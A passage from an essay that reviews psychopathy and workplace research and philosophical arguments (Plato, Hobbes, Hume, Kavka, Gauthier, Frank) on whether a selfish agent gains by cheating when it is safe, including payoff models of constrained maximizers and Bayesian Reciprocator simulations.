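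A fourth idea, the compensatory model, is close to the third. According to this model, some callous people gradually develop unusually good self-control, which keeps their antisocial impulses in check. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* supports it with brain scans of two groups, of 80 and 64 people. Those with higher psychopathy scores had denser grey matter in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in impulse control. In the second group, the denser grey matter was associated with callous traits but not with impulsive ones. But denser tissue is only an indirect sign of self-control, and a single scan cannot show whether self-control developed over time.

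### Young offenders who stop offending

Emily Lasko and David Chester tested the compensatory model in a 2021 study. They used records of 1,354 American adolescents who had each committed a serious offence. Every six months for seven years, the adolescents answered questions about their psychopathic traits, their impulse control, how well they suppressed aggression, and any new crimes. Lasko and Chester called those who reported no new crimes "successful".

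Adolescents who started out more grandiose and manipulative showed steeper increases in both impulse control and the ability to suppress aggression. Ellwood (2021), in *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates ‘successful’ from ‘unsuccessful’ psychopaths*, reports that the link with impulse control was nearly twice as strong among those who did not reoffend (the "successful" group), and the link with suppressing aggression was more than twice as strong. These ratios compare how closely the traits were associated with the increases, not how much self-control each group gained. Lasko and Chester add that the successful group may gain self-control faster than more prosocial adolescents but still end up with less.

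Young (2020) reports in *“Successful” psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses* that the pattern stayed much the same when the researchers changed their definition of success, either by allowing a different number of new offences or by counting enrolment in school as success.

There are simpler explanations for part of this. Adolescents who begin with poor self-control have more room to improve, and most people calm down as they leave their teens. The adolescents also reported their own crimes and self-control. A manipulative young offender has reason to tell researchers that he has stopped offending and learned to control his temper. If some did so, the manipulative adolescents who seemed most successful would also seem to have gained the most self-control, whether or not they had changed.

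Other research on young offenders also points to impulsiveness as the more damaging component. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathic traits were moderately linked to juvenile delinquency, impulsivity more strongly than callousness. Among young offenders, the most consistent predictors of reoffending are an impulsive lifestyle and earlier antisocial behaviour. Earlier antisocial behaviour is weak evidence about personality, since using it amounts to predicting crime from past crime.

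*Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes a group of adolescents who remained callous over time but had few conduct problems. They were not very anxious and seldom lashed out when provoked. Better control of their emotions may have protected them from conduct problems, although they may also have had less to be angry about.

### Income and careers

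Several studies have judged success by money and careers, a higher standard than staying out of trouble. *Psychopathic personality traits and life-success* (Ullrich, Farrington and Coid, 2008) examined a group of London men at age 48. Its measure of status and wealth combined social class, income, home ownership, the number of rooms at home and whether a man supervised others at work. Men with more impulsive and antisocial traits had less status and wealth. Charm and a readiness to deceive, which earlier researchers had thought might help people professionally, did not predict greater status or wealth.

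Eisenbarth, Hart and Sedikides (2018), in *Do psychopathic traits predict professional success?*, surveyed 439 employees in the United Kingdom about their satisfaction with their career, promotions and salary. They also built an index of material success from salary, number of promotions and signs of standing, such as office size and having a company car. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with satisfaction and with material success. The first three traits come from the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, in which coldheartedness means callousness.

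| Trait | Satisfaction | Material success |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred impulsivity | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Coldheartedness | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Fearless dominance | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Impulsive people were slightly less satisfied with their careers but no worse off materially. Coldhearted people did about as well as anyone else on both measures. Fearless dominance was associated with a little more material success, but this link disappeared when Eisenbarth and colleagues took account of extraversion, other personality traits, gender and time in the job. All these links are weak. A correlation of 0.15 means the trait accounts for about 2% of the differences between people.

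The sample probably hides some of the harm that impulsiveness does, because Eisenbarth and colleagues excluded people without a full-time job, whom impulsiveness may have harmed most. Only 19 of the 439 participants were in upper management, too few to learn much about the very successful. The index of material success was also crude, because it recorded salaries in steps of £20,000 when the average salary was only about £27,000.

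*Aspects of psychopathic personality relate to lower subjective and objective professional success*, a later study from New Zealand, found that both impulsive and coldhearted people had less objective success. After adjusting for age, gender, education and time in the job, only coldheartedness was still linked to less success. The traits also predicted success a year later. Adjusting for education can hide one of the main ways impulsiveness does harm, since someone who drops out of university on a whim may earn less for decades. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that callous people do as well as others so long as they control themselves.

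The largest review of psychopathic traits and behaviour at work also suggests that self-controlled psychopaths do better. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) combined 166 samples totalling 49,350 people. Workers with stronger psychopathic traits did their jobs worse, helped less beyond their duties and harmed their employers or colleagues more. These effects were mostly stronger for the impulsive component of psychopathy than for the callous one.

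But these mainly measure what other people get from the worker. A selfish employee who stops helping colleagues has saved himself effort, and one who steals without anyone noticing is richer. Their employers are worse off, and Roth and Klehe count both as bad behaviour, but neither has failed by his own standards. To know whether either of them made a mistake, we would also have to know how much his behaviour later harmed him.

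### Power

A selfish person may care more about power than about being good at the job, and power also helps in getting other things. *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) measured students' personalities and followed up with them about 14 years later. Disagreeable people, as the paper uses the term, are quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. Disagreeableness had almost no relation to power at work in either of two samples, with standardized coefficients of 0.05 (457 people) and 0.02 (214 people). Extraverts had more power in both samples, with coefficients of about 0.25.

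For the second sample, Anderson and colleagues also asked coworkers how each person behaved. Disagreeable people were more aggressive, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and considerate, which was associated with having less power. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This held in both harsh and friendly workplaces, and for both men and women.

Selfishness might still help a patient person gain power. Disagreeable people are often openly rude, but a patient selfish person would have no reason to be. He could intimidate a rival when it helped and be generous whenever someone important was watching. People who behaved generously tended to have more power (a correlation of 0.36), as did people who behaved aggressively (0.21). Coworkers can only judge the generosity they see, so a selfish person who was good at appearing generous might do better than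 someone who was just nice. The participants also chose which coworkers would rate them, which would have made it easier for such a person to hide his selfishness.

Research on leaders has found similar results. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) reviewed 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to lead and slightly more effective, while women with them were no more likely to lead and were less effective. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level may be best for a leader, perhaps because bold people find it easier to make hard decisions. If that is the reason, the benefit comes from boldness rather than callousness.

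To show that self-controlled psychopaths do better than impulsive ones, researchers would have to compare equally callous people who differ in self-control. None of these findings comes from such a comparison. Most compare people by one trait at a time, or by a single score that combines several. Lasko and Chester come closest, but they measure success by whether people avoid reoffending. The rest of the evidence suggests that impulsiveness does some harm, boldness may help a little, and callousness makes little difference or is a mild disadvantage.

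### Do impulsive people fail by their own standards?

An impulsive person who loses his job has not necessarily made a mistake, because he may have cared more about having fun than about keeping the job. The psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues used a simpler test in *Response Perseveration in Psychopaths* (1987). Prisoners turned over cards on a computer screen, winning 5 cents for each face card and losing 5 cents for each number card. They could stop at any time. Nine of the first ten cards were winners, then eight of the next ten, and so on, until the last ten all lost. A player who stopped after 40 or 50 cards would be a dollar ahead, while one who played all 100 would be 50 cents behind.

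Psychopathic prisoners kept playing a card game for longer than other prisoners and lost more money. They did about as well as the others in a version that showed a running record of wins and losses and made players wait five seconds after each card. They seem to have been able to see when to stop, but only if something interrupted them. Or they may have enjoyed playing, and the waiting made the game duller. On the face of it, though, they wanted money and lost it needlessly, in a game that didn't affect anyone else's interests.

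*Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy* (Jay Hosking and colleagues, 2017) reports brain scans of male prisoners choosing between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. In prisoners with stronger psychopathic traits, a brain region involved in reward responded more strongly to how much they valued the options. It was also less closely connected to a prefrontal region that seems to regulate it. Prisoners with a weaker connection between the two regions had more convictions. This fits the idea that an exaggerated response to rewards gets people into trouble, but prison or drug use might also have affected the prisoners' brains.

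An impatient person fails by his own standards when he keeps abandoning his own plans, though impatience is not irrational in itself. Suppose he values a reward at its amount divided by 1 + 0.05D, where D is the number of days he has to wait. He would take 50 euros today over 100 euros in 30 days, because the later sum is worth 40 euros to him now. If both payments were a year further away, he would prefer the 100 euros, which would be worth 4.8 euros to him now, compared with 2.6 for the 50. But when the year was over, he would change his mind and take the 50. A person whose discount factor δ stayed the same for every round would never reverse his choice like this, however impatient he was.

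Experiments on waiting for money usually measure how impatient people are, not whether they later abandon a plan. So impulsive people's steep discounting is weak evidence that they are irrational. The card game is better evidence, because the losses came within minutes.

Philosophers disagree about what such results mean. In *Moral Unreason* (2005), Heidi Maibom argued that psychopathic people have impaired practical reason. Pursuing a goal requires paying attention to the means and noticing when they stop working, and psychopathic people are often bad at this. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti replied in *Instrumental Rationality in Psychopathy* (2016) that experiments like Newman's do not show this directly. The players may not have known that their luck had changed, and acting sensibly on incomplete information is not irrational. The players' better results in the slower game support this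 reply, because they used the information once they had time to take it in.

Their dispute matters less here than for questions of blame, because an agent who doesn't notice that it is losing will keep losing, whether or not the failure counts as irrational. But if the problem is attention, reminders and quick penalties may get impulsive people to cooperate when distant threats do not.

In *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits* (2013), Gary Watson observes that psychopathic people, as psychiatrists usually describe them, neglect their own interests as well as other people's, and he asks whether both failings have the same cause. Perhaps they have desires but do not really value anything over time, including their own future. On this view, an impulsive psychopath has hardly any lasting interests for his behaviour to damage, so he is not an egoist who pursues his interests badly. We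 can therefore learn little from his life about an agent that does have lasting interests.

How closely callousness and impulsivity go together depends on the questionnaire. In Eisenbarth and colleagues' questionnaire, coldheartedness is largely independent of impulsivity. Among players of Testori and colleagues' online shopkeeper game, meanness and disinhibition were strongly correlated. So callous people are not always careless about their own interests, but people who are both callous and prudent may be less common than the idea of the successful psychopath suggests.

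### Does self-control lead to cooperation?

If self-controlled callous people live better than impulsive ones, this would show that self-control benefits them, but not that cooperation does, because self-control helps in many other ways. A person with good self-control saves money, finishes her degree, drinks less and keeps her temper at work, all of which would help her even if she cheated everyone she could.

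Self-control also makes it easier to exploit people well. A patient thief may spend years becoming a trusted bookkeeper, while an impulsive one takes a wallet when he sees it. The patient thief needs foresight to wait for the best time to steal, like the shop assistant who waits for the one night when the till is unusually full.

Sharon Ishikawa and colleagues recruited men from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles for *Autonomic Stress Reactivity and Executive Functions in Successful and Unsuccessful Criminal Psychopaths From the Community* (2001), one of the best-known studies of successful psychopaths. The "successful" men were psychopathic and admitted to crimes but had no convictions. They did better than the convicted psychopaths on a test of planning and mental flexibility, and their hearts reacted more strongly when they gave a speech about their own faults. These differences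 are uncertain because the successful group had only 13 men. If they are real, they suggest that foresight and normal nervousness help criminals avoid conviction, but not that these traits lead them to cooperate.

In most personality research, the closest match for a patient exploiter is the Machiavellian. Machiavellians seemed to stop cheating when Jones and Paulhus warned them of checks. Dolan (2025), in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, describes a meta-analysis by Alexander Marbut, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé that covered 163 samples and more than half a million people. Followers of Machiavellian leaders reported more abuse, more burnout and lower job satisfaction. Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variation in how people rated the relationship between leader and follower.

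Despite this, Machiavellian people were as likely as others to be in leadership roles, and their bosses and coworkers were as likely to think them effective. Human Resources Online's *Do narcissists and psychopaths earn more?* reports that Daniel Spurk, Anita Keller and Andreas Hirschi even linked Machiavellian traits to holding leadership positions among German employees. So treating subordinates badly does not seem to harm Machiavellian people's careers much. But it does not reliably benefit them either, and it may make them unhappy in ways that these studies did not measure. Marbut thinks that leaders who act this way risk making their followers despise them, for little economic gain.

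### The exploiters nobody finds

The most successful exploiters are the hardest to study, because much of their success comes from going unnoticed. In 2010, researchers asked American lawyers, psychologists and professors of clinical psychology whether they had ever known a successful psychopath. Young reports that the people the respondents described seemed more self-disciplined and driven than typical psychopaths. But the survey could not include psychopaths whom nobody suspected. Similarly, Marbut writes that bosses and colleagues often do not realize how badly the worst leaders treat the people below them.

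Missing these people can reverse a result. Imagine 100 callous people with good self-control, with the following invented incomes:

| Group | Number of people | Average income (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 75 | 40,000 |
| Exploit others and get away with it | 15 | 60,000 |
| Exploit others and get caught | 10 | 20,000 |

The 25 exploiters earn 44,000 euros a year on average, 4,000 more than the cooperators. But researchers who relied on convictions or dismissals would identify only the last ten. They would count the other 15 as honest, which would raise the average income of the apparently honest people to about 43,300 euros. They would then wrongly conclude that exploiting others lowers a person's income by more than 23,000 euros.

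Nobody knows how large the hidden group is among callous people, but it can be large among companies. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered in normal times. The estimate is based on frauds that came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its former clients, including many that nobody had suspected, came under unusually close scrutiny. Researchers who study only known cheats can therefore miss most of the cheating, although companies are not people and a fraud that stays hidden is not necessarily profitable.

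The people in all these studies also live among others who are mostly trusting and trustworthy. Trusting people are easier to exploit. In Balbuena and colleagues' study, for example, high scorers came out slightly ahead of low-scoring partners but did worse against each other. But people who care about fairness punish cheats even at a loss to themselves and stay loyal to honest partners, which makes cooperation more profitable for everyone, including the callous. Both effects would change if fewer people were trusting or cared about fairness.

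### What would settle it

A better study would compare people who are equally callous and equally self-controlled but treat others differently. Researchers could measure callousness and self-control separately in a large group of young people and follow all of them for several decades, including any who went to prison or left the workforce. They would need to learn about exploitation from sources the exploiter does not control, such as random audits and anonymous interviews with former subordinates and partners. They would also have to judge success by what each person wanted, whether that was money, status, free time or excitement.

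If patient exploiters did worse than patient cooperators, even after counting those who got away with it, a far-sighted agent who doesn't care about others would have reason to cooperate, at least in societies like ours. If they did better, such an agent would have reason to exploit carefully chosen victims. The answer might well differ between places with strong and weak enforcement.

Even this study would leave some doubt, because people choose when to exploit others. A bookkeeper may steal because she has found an unusually safe way to do it, so her gains would not show that an honest bookkeeper elsewhere could profit by stealing. To find that out, researchers would need a situation where something outside people's control made cheating easier or harder to get away with. For example, an employer might introduce random checks at some branches but not others. Researchers could then see whether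 callous, self-controlled employees cheated more at the unchecked branches, and whether those who did were still better off years later.

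## Should a selfish agent cheat when it is safe?

Suppose a bookkeeper retires on Friday and moves abroad. She knows of an account holding 30,000 euros that the client has forgotten and nobody else checks. In a long relationship, even a small chance of discovery can deter a selfish person from cheating, but the bookkeeper has no future dealings with the client to lose. If she does not care about the client, should she take the money?

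Philosophers have argued about such cases since Plato, usually while asking whether being just is in a person's interest. They differ mainly in what they assume about getting caught and about people's mistakes.

### Glaucon's ring

In book 2 of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about Gyges, a shepherd who took a ring from a corpse and found that turning it made him invisible. Gyges then seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne. Glaucon imagines giving such rings to a just man and an unjust man, and predicts that both would steal and kill as they pleased. He does not believe that injustice is the better life, but he argues for it as well as he can because he wants to hear Socrates refute it.

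An agent without prosocial motives will cheat when it is safe, almost by definition. The same prediction is probably too pessimistic for people in general, since about a fifth of the Bavarian church members paid a tax that nobody enforced.

Glaucon then makes the test harder. He gives the unjust man a perfect reputation for justice and the just man the worst reputation possible, and lets both keep them until they die. Honesty now brings only punishment, and no reply to Glaucon can depend on the cheat being caught. His brother Adeimantus addresses the practical worry that wrongdoing is hard to hide. He answers that "Nothing great is easy", and that people can form secret clubs and hire teachers of rhetoric to win over the courts.

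Plato's own answer, developed over much of the rest of the dialogue, is that injustice puts a person's soul in disorder, with appetite ruling reason, and that nobody can live well in that state. This applies even if the cheat is never caught, but he assumes that her soul is disordered and that this is bad for her whatever she wants. A bookkeeper who steals once, calmly and after careful thought, is not obviously ruled by her appetites. And if an ordered soul is not among her goals, Plato has not shown that stealing is a poor way to achieve them.

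### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes did not grant his opponent a magic ring. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), he answers a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break any agreement when breaking it is to his benefit. Hobbes limits the dispute to agreements that somebody has the power to enforce or that the other side has already carried out. In the latter case, the Foole has what he wanted and only has to decide whether to pay for it. Hobbes replies roughly as follows:

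1. We should judge an action by what the agent could foresee. A lucky result does not make a reckless act wise.
2. Where no common power protects people, nobody can survive without allies.
3. A man who breaks his agreements, and so declares that he thinks this reasonable, can join or stay in an alliance only if the others make a mistake about him.
4. He cannot reasonably count on their mistake.
5. So by breaking his agreements, he acts against his own survival.

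Hobbes accepts that some cheats go uncaught and survive because of other people's errors, but he assumes that the cheats could not have foreseen those errors. He also assumes that losing one's allies is fatal, so even a small risk of losing them is too large.

The third step works only if the breach is public. But Hobbes's Foole speaks in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue". If he keeps quiet and breaks one agreement in secret, he has not declared his view to anyone.

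The fourth step is doubtful too, because the overall rate of people's errors is often predictable. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Likewise, Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and a fraudster can take that rate into account. If prison would be as bad for the bookkeeper as losing 500,000 euros, she gains by stealing whenever the chance of being caught is below 6%. Hobbes's reply is therefore strongest where exclusion means death, and weaker where a cheat can survive it or move to another country.

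According to Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Hobbes gets people to keep agreements by having them consider the wider consequences of breaking them. Once someone considers how breaking an agreement would affect her chances of survival, she no longer prefers to break it. The philosopher David Gauthier objected that such a person "exhibits no real constraint", because she is still doing whatever benefits her most. If the wider consequences also favour cheating, as they may on the bookkeeper's last day, Hobbes gives her no further reason not to cheat.

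### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume describes a "sensible knave" in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and that society could not survive without respect for property. But he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions", cheating only when it would add a good deal to his fortune without doing much damage to society.

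Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would satisfy a selfish man who cheats only when it is safe. He first appeals to conscience, arguing that honest people hate treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it and need peace of mind to be happy. This argument applies even if nobody finds out, but only to people who have such feelings. Hume says that a man who lacks them has lost "a considerable motive to virtue" and will probably behave accordingly.

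Hume adds that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to give in to a tempting opportunity and lose everyone's trust for good. He assumes that the knave himself will make a mistake, whereas Hobbes assumes that the knave cannot rely on the mistakes of others. Hume's warning applies best to impulsive people, like the psychopathic prisoners who kept turning over losing cards. It has less force against someone with good self-control, and still less against someone who means to cheat only once.

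Finally, Hume argues that even a knave who is never caught is a dupe. He has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws", although the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost almost nothing. This argument relies on a view of which pleasures are worth having. If the bookkeeper wants a yacht and never thinks about her character, then by her own standards she has not been duped.

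### Rules for people who misjudge the risk

The philosopher Gregory Kavka developed the point about mistakes into a more general defence of honesty. In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), he read Hobbes as a "rule egoist", someone who recommends following the rules that best serve one's interests instead of judging each case separately. A selfish person has reason to do this if she is bad at recognizing when breaking a rule would benefit her.

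A shop assistant would risk a job worth 20,000 euros to him by stealing 50 euros. Stealing pays if the chance of being caught is below 0.25%. Suppose that 90% of the occasions that look safe to him are safe, with a risk of 0.1%, but on the other 10% the owner has marked the notes and the risk is 5%. The average risk is then 0.59%, so each theft gains him 50 euros but costs him 118 on average. If he can't tell these occasions apart, he does better never to steal, even though nine out of ten thefts would have been worth the risk.

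A selfish person has good reason to distrust her own judgement that cheating is safe, because the occasions that look safest will include those where she has overlooked something. The strength of this reason depends on how much she could gain. An average risk of being caught that deters her from stealing a small sum from a till would not deter her from stealing 5,000 euros. It also depends on how good her judgement is, because someone who could spot marked notes in the till would not need a rule against cheating when it looks safe.

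In an earlier essay, *The Reconciliation Project* (1984), Kavka argued that a moral way of life is prudent for most people in a society with reasonably effective sanctions. He did not try to show that every moral act benefits the person who does it. The sanctions include guilt as well as punishment, so his case is weaker for people without a conscience. He also doubted that his argument could cover everything that powerful groups owe to weak ones. A selfish agent can accept all of this and still conclude that the forgotten account is an exception.

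### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to close this gap. He thought Hobbes should have asked which disposition benefits an agent, instead of which act does.

Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits him most, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer does her part in an agreement if she expects the others to do theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. She acts like a straightforward maximizer when she thinks she is dealing with them. She also accepts only terms that are close to fair. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) explains Gauthier's reason, which is that people would offer her very little if they knew she would cooperate for any gain at all.

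A straightforward maximizer defects because defection earns more whatever the other person does, but an agent's disposition also affects how others treat it. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and refuse to deal with cheats.

Real people are not transparent. Gauthier calls them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. To find out when constraint still pays, he gave the four outcomes these values:

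| Outcome for the agent | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 2/3 |
| Neither cooperates | 1/3 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 |

Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one when they meet.

Anyone can expect at least 1/3 by not cooperating. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 if she meets one of her own kind and they recognize each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses 1/3 if she meets a straightforward maximizer who fools her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is therefore

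1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever he meets a constrained maximizer and fools her, so he expects

1/3 + 2rq/3.

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger, which means that rp > 2rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

The 2 is there because, with these payoffs, cheating a cooperator gains twice as much as cooperating with one. The other term shows how much harder it is to be trustworthy when few others are:

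| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed | Highest q that still allows this, if p is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 10% | 11 | 9% |
| 1% | 101 | 1% |

Gauthier concluded that people should learn to judge sincerity. Those who judge it badly will not benefit from being trustworthy, but he blamed their poor judgement rather than their trustworthiness.

His calculation leaves out the possibility that a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a cheat, and so defects on someone who cooperates. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds it. With the payoffs above, this makes constraint slightly more attractive, because the two agents receive 1 and 0, which average more than the 1/3 each would get without cooperating. If everyone judges strangers correctly with the same probability, and half the population are constrained maximizers,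 constraint is the better strategy when people are right more than 75% of the time. Without the correction, the threshold is about 79%.

Franssen's main criticism is that the argument works only for one person joining a population whose members follow fixed rules. If the others are rational too, they are making the same choice, so r is not fixed. If everyone else is a straightforward maximizer, a lone constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with and sometimes gets fooled, so she earns less than they do. Nobody therefore has a selfish reason to be the first to change.

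### Keeping the disposition after it has paid off

Even if it pays to become a constrained maximizer, it may not be rational to act like one. Gauthier argues that acquiring this disposition is rational because it pays, and then that it is rational to do what the disposition requires. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out this step from disposition to action, which critics attack.

A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives reason to doubt that an act is rational just because it was rational to become someone who would do it. An armed robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, it may be prudent for a selfish agent to become someone who won't cheat even when it is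 safe, but still imprudent to pass up each safe chance to cheat.

Zenzinger describes a further problem, in which a player is a constrained maximizer only until her partner has committed himself. Her preferences have not changed, so she would then gain by dropping the disposition and cheating. If her partner foresees this, he will not trust her. To earn his trust, she would have to give up the ability to change back. Gauthier seems to need the argument, which Zenzinger supplies, that if a disposition is worth having, it is also rational to do whatever is necessary to have it, including making it permanent.

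But an agent may be unable to do that, as Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. He pays tomorrow morning, whether or not you later drink it. You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, but it is hard to form the intention because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

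Gauthier replies that a constrained maximizer "reasons in a different way" and does not reopen the question when the time comes. Such an agent may be possible, and perhaps fortunate, but his reply gives a bookkeeper who never became one no reason to leave the money in the account on her last day. She has already received or missed whatever she could have gained from being trustworthy. She would leave the money alone if she had bound herself years ago, but since she did not, binding herself on Friday would only cost her 30,000 euros.

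A straightforward maximizer can also have a reason to cooperate if others can detect her plans. In *Translucent Players* (2016), a player who plans to defect faces a probability α that the other player notices and defects too. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, and that she thinks he will cooperate with probability β unless he notices a plan to defect. She expects βb − c if she cooperates and (1 − α)βb if she plans to defect, so cooperating is better if αβb > c. For example, if c is 1, b is 3 and β is 80%, she does better by cooperating when the chance that he would notice is at least 42%.

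If a selfish agent's face would give away a plan to cheat, she can have reason to cooperate without any lasting disposition to do so. This holds only while her partner can still change his mind when he notices the plan. Hobbes's Foole has already received the other side's part of the bargain, so he can no longer lose anything in that deal by what his face reveals.

### Imitators and real feelings

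If trustworthy people attract good partners, a selfish person could do even better by merely seeming trustworthy. When half the population are constrained maximizers, each earns at most 1/2 on average, while a perfect imitator, whom they all trust, earns 2/3.

Imitation stops working when imitators become too common. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 if she trusts someone genuine, 0 if she trusts an imitator, and 1/3 if she refuses to deal. So she should stop trusting people who look honest once more than half of them are imitators. This limits the number of imitators, but it gives no single imitator a reason to reform.

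The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that few people can convincingly imitate an honest person, because emotions are hard to fake. A person who feels guilty about cheating will not cheat even when it is safe. Others can recognize her partly by her blushes, tone of voice and facial expressions, which people control poorly, and so they choose her for jobs and partnerships where nobody could check on her. She therefore benefits from her guilt, even though it stops her from profiting by cheating. Frank did not expect cheats to disappear, because if nearly everyone were honest, people would stop taking the trouble to examine each other, and cheats would do well again.

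His evidence includes an experiment he ran with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three, for half an hour in the main version, then each played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the other two and predicted what each would do. Players defected 26% of the time overall, but 57% of the time when their partner had predicted it. People could evidently tell something about each other's intentions.

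The players could not tell cooperators from defectors nearly well enough to satisfy Gauthier's condition. The figures imply that they trusted 89% of those who went on to cooperate and about 60% of those who went on to defect, a ratio of 1.5. With 74% of people cooperating, Gauthier's payoffs require a ratio of about 2.4, even after the correction for accidents. The comparison is rough, because some of the cooperators may have been willing to cooperate with anybody. But a defector would have come out ahead in such a population.

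Manson and colleagues' students, who did not know that a game was coming, could not identify the defectors. Frank's participants did better, but they knew about the game beforehand and could watch how others reacted to the subject. In real life, people often know each other for years before entrusting each other with anything valuable, which should make judging easier, but experienced cheats have also had years of practice.

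Frank's argument implies that the better people are at spotting fake feelings, the more reason a selfish agent has to acquire real feelings of guilt. But the agent may have no way to acquire them, and if it does, it will no longer want to take the forgotten money.

### Agents that infer each other's motives

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent somewhat like Gauthier's that judges others only by what they do. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" chooses the action with the highest value of

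its own payoff + (the other's payoff × its belief that the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator).

That belief is a probability, which starts at 0.5. If the agent can give up 1 to give somebody 3, it does so as long as the probability is above one third. If the other player refuses to help without good reason, the probability falls and the agent stops giving. But if he refuses to help someone who has just been selfish, the agent considers that he may be a fellow Reciprocator withholding help for that reason.

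Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had Reciprocators compete with selfish and unconditionally generous agents in simulated populations of ten, where more successful types spread. The costs and benefits changed at every encounter, so agents could not apply a simple rule like tit-for-tat. The selfish type became the most common when a pair met only once or twice, in private, but the Reciprocators did when a pair met three or more times.

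Reciprocators could also flourish when no pair met twice, provided that enough of the others were watching. The selfish type won again when observation was rare, or when everyone watched but 7.5% or more of what they saw was wrong. Reciprocators flourished in much the same conditions that would give a selfish agent reason to cooperate anyway, so their success does not overturn the case for cheating when nobody is looking.

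Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that the Reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". Nobody can look like a Reciprocator for long without helping people, but an agent can adopt the behaviour without adopting the values behind it. The selfish agents in these simulations took the best payoff available at each encounter. None of them built up trust in order to abuse it later, as a selfish player does in Kreps and colleagues' model. A selfish bookkeeper who behaved perfectly for thirty years before cheating would look just like a Reciprocator until she cheated. Reciprocators can quickly detect someone who cheats several times, but they would detect the bookkeeper too late because she needs to cheat only once.

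### Is such an agent still selfish?

Some of these ideas do not change an agent's motives. Kavka's rule follower is honest because she distrusts her own judgement, and a translucent player is honest because others might detect her plans. Either would cheat if she were certain that nobody could find out or respond.

The Bayesian Reciprocator is different, because its utility includes its partners' payoffs. It has a social preference by Fehr and Charness's definition, although only towards those it believes to be like itself. Frank's honest person also has a prosocial motive, guilt.

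Gauthier's agent, the constrained maximizer, is harder to classify. Gauthier does not assume that she feels sympathy for her partner or values his payoff. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, suggests that she differs from a straightforward maximizer in the question she asks. A straightforward maximizer asks what he should do, given what he expects from others, while a constrained maximizer works out what they should do together and then does her part. Sugden considers this a form of "team reasoning". His example is two footballers who score only if one passes to the side the other is running towards. Each wants a goal, but neither can work out where to go just by asking what the other will do, because the other is asking the same thing. They can solve the problem if both ask which combination of moves is best for both of them and each then makes their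 own move.

Unlike the footballers, however, the constrained maximizer is tempted to cheat. When she keeps an agreement that she could safely break, she knowingly loses by it. She keeps it because she agreed to, which is a prosocial motive in the sense used here, even if she originally adopted the disposition for profit.

One could test whether an agent is a true constrained maximizer by offering her a pill that would secretly and permanently remove her disposition to keep agreements once her partner had done his part. If she had only been pretending to have the disposition, she would not need the pill to cheat. If she were selfish but had somehow bound herself to cooperate, she would gladly take it. A true constrained maximizer would refuse, because taking it would be a way of breaking the agreement.

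## Could a society of purely selfish agents hold together?

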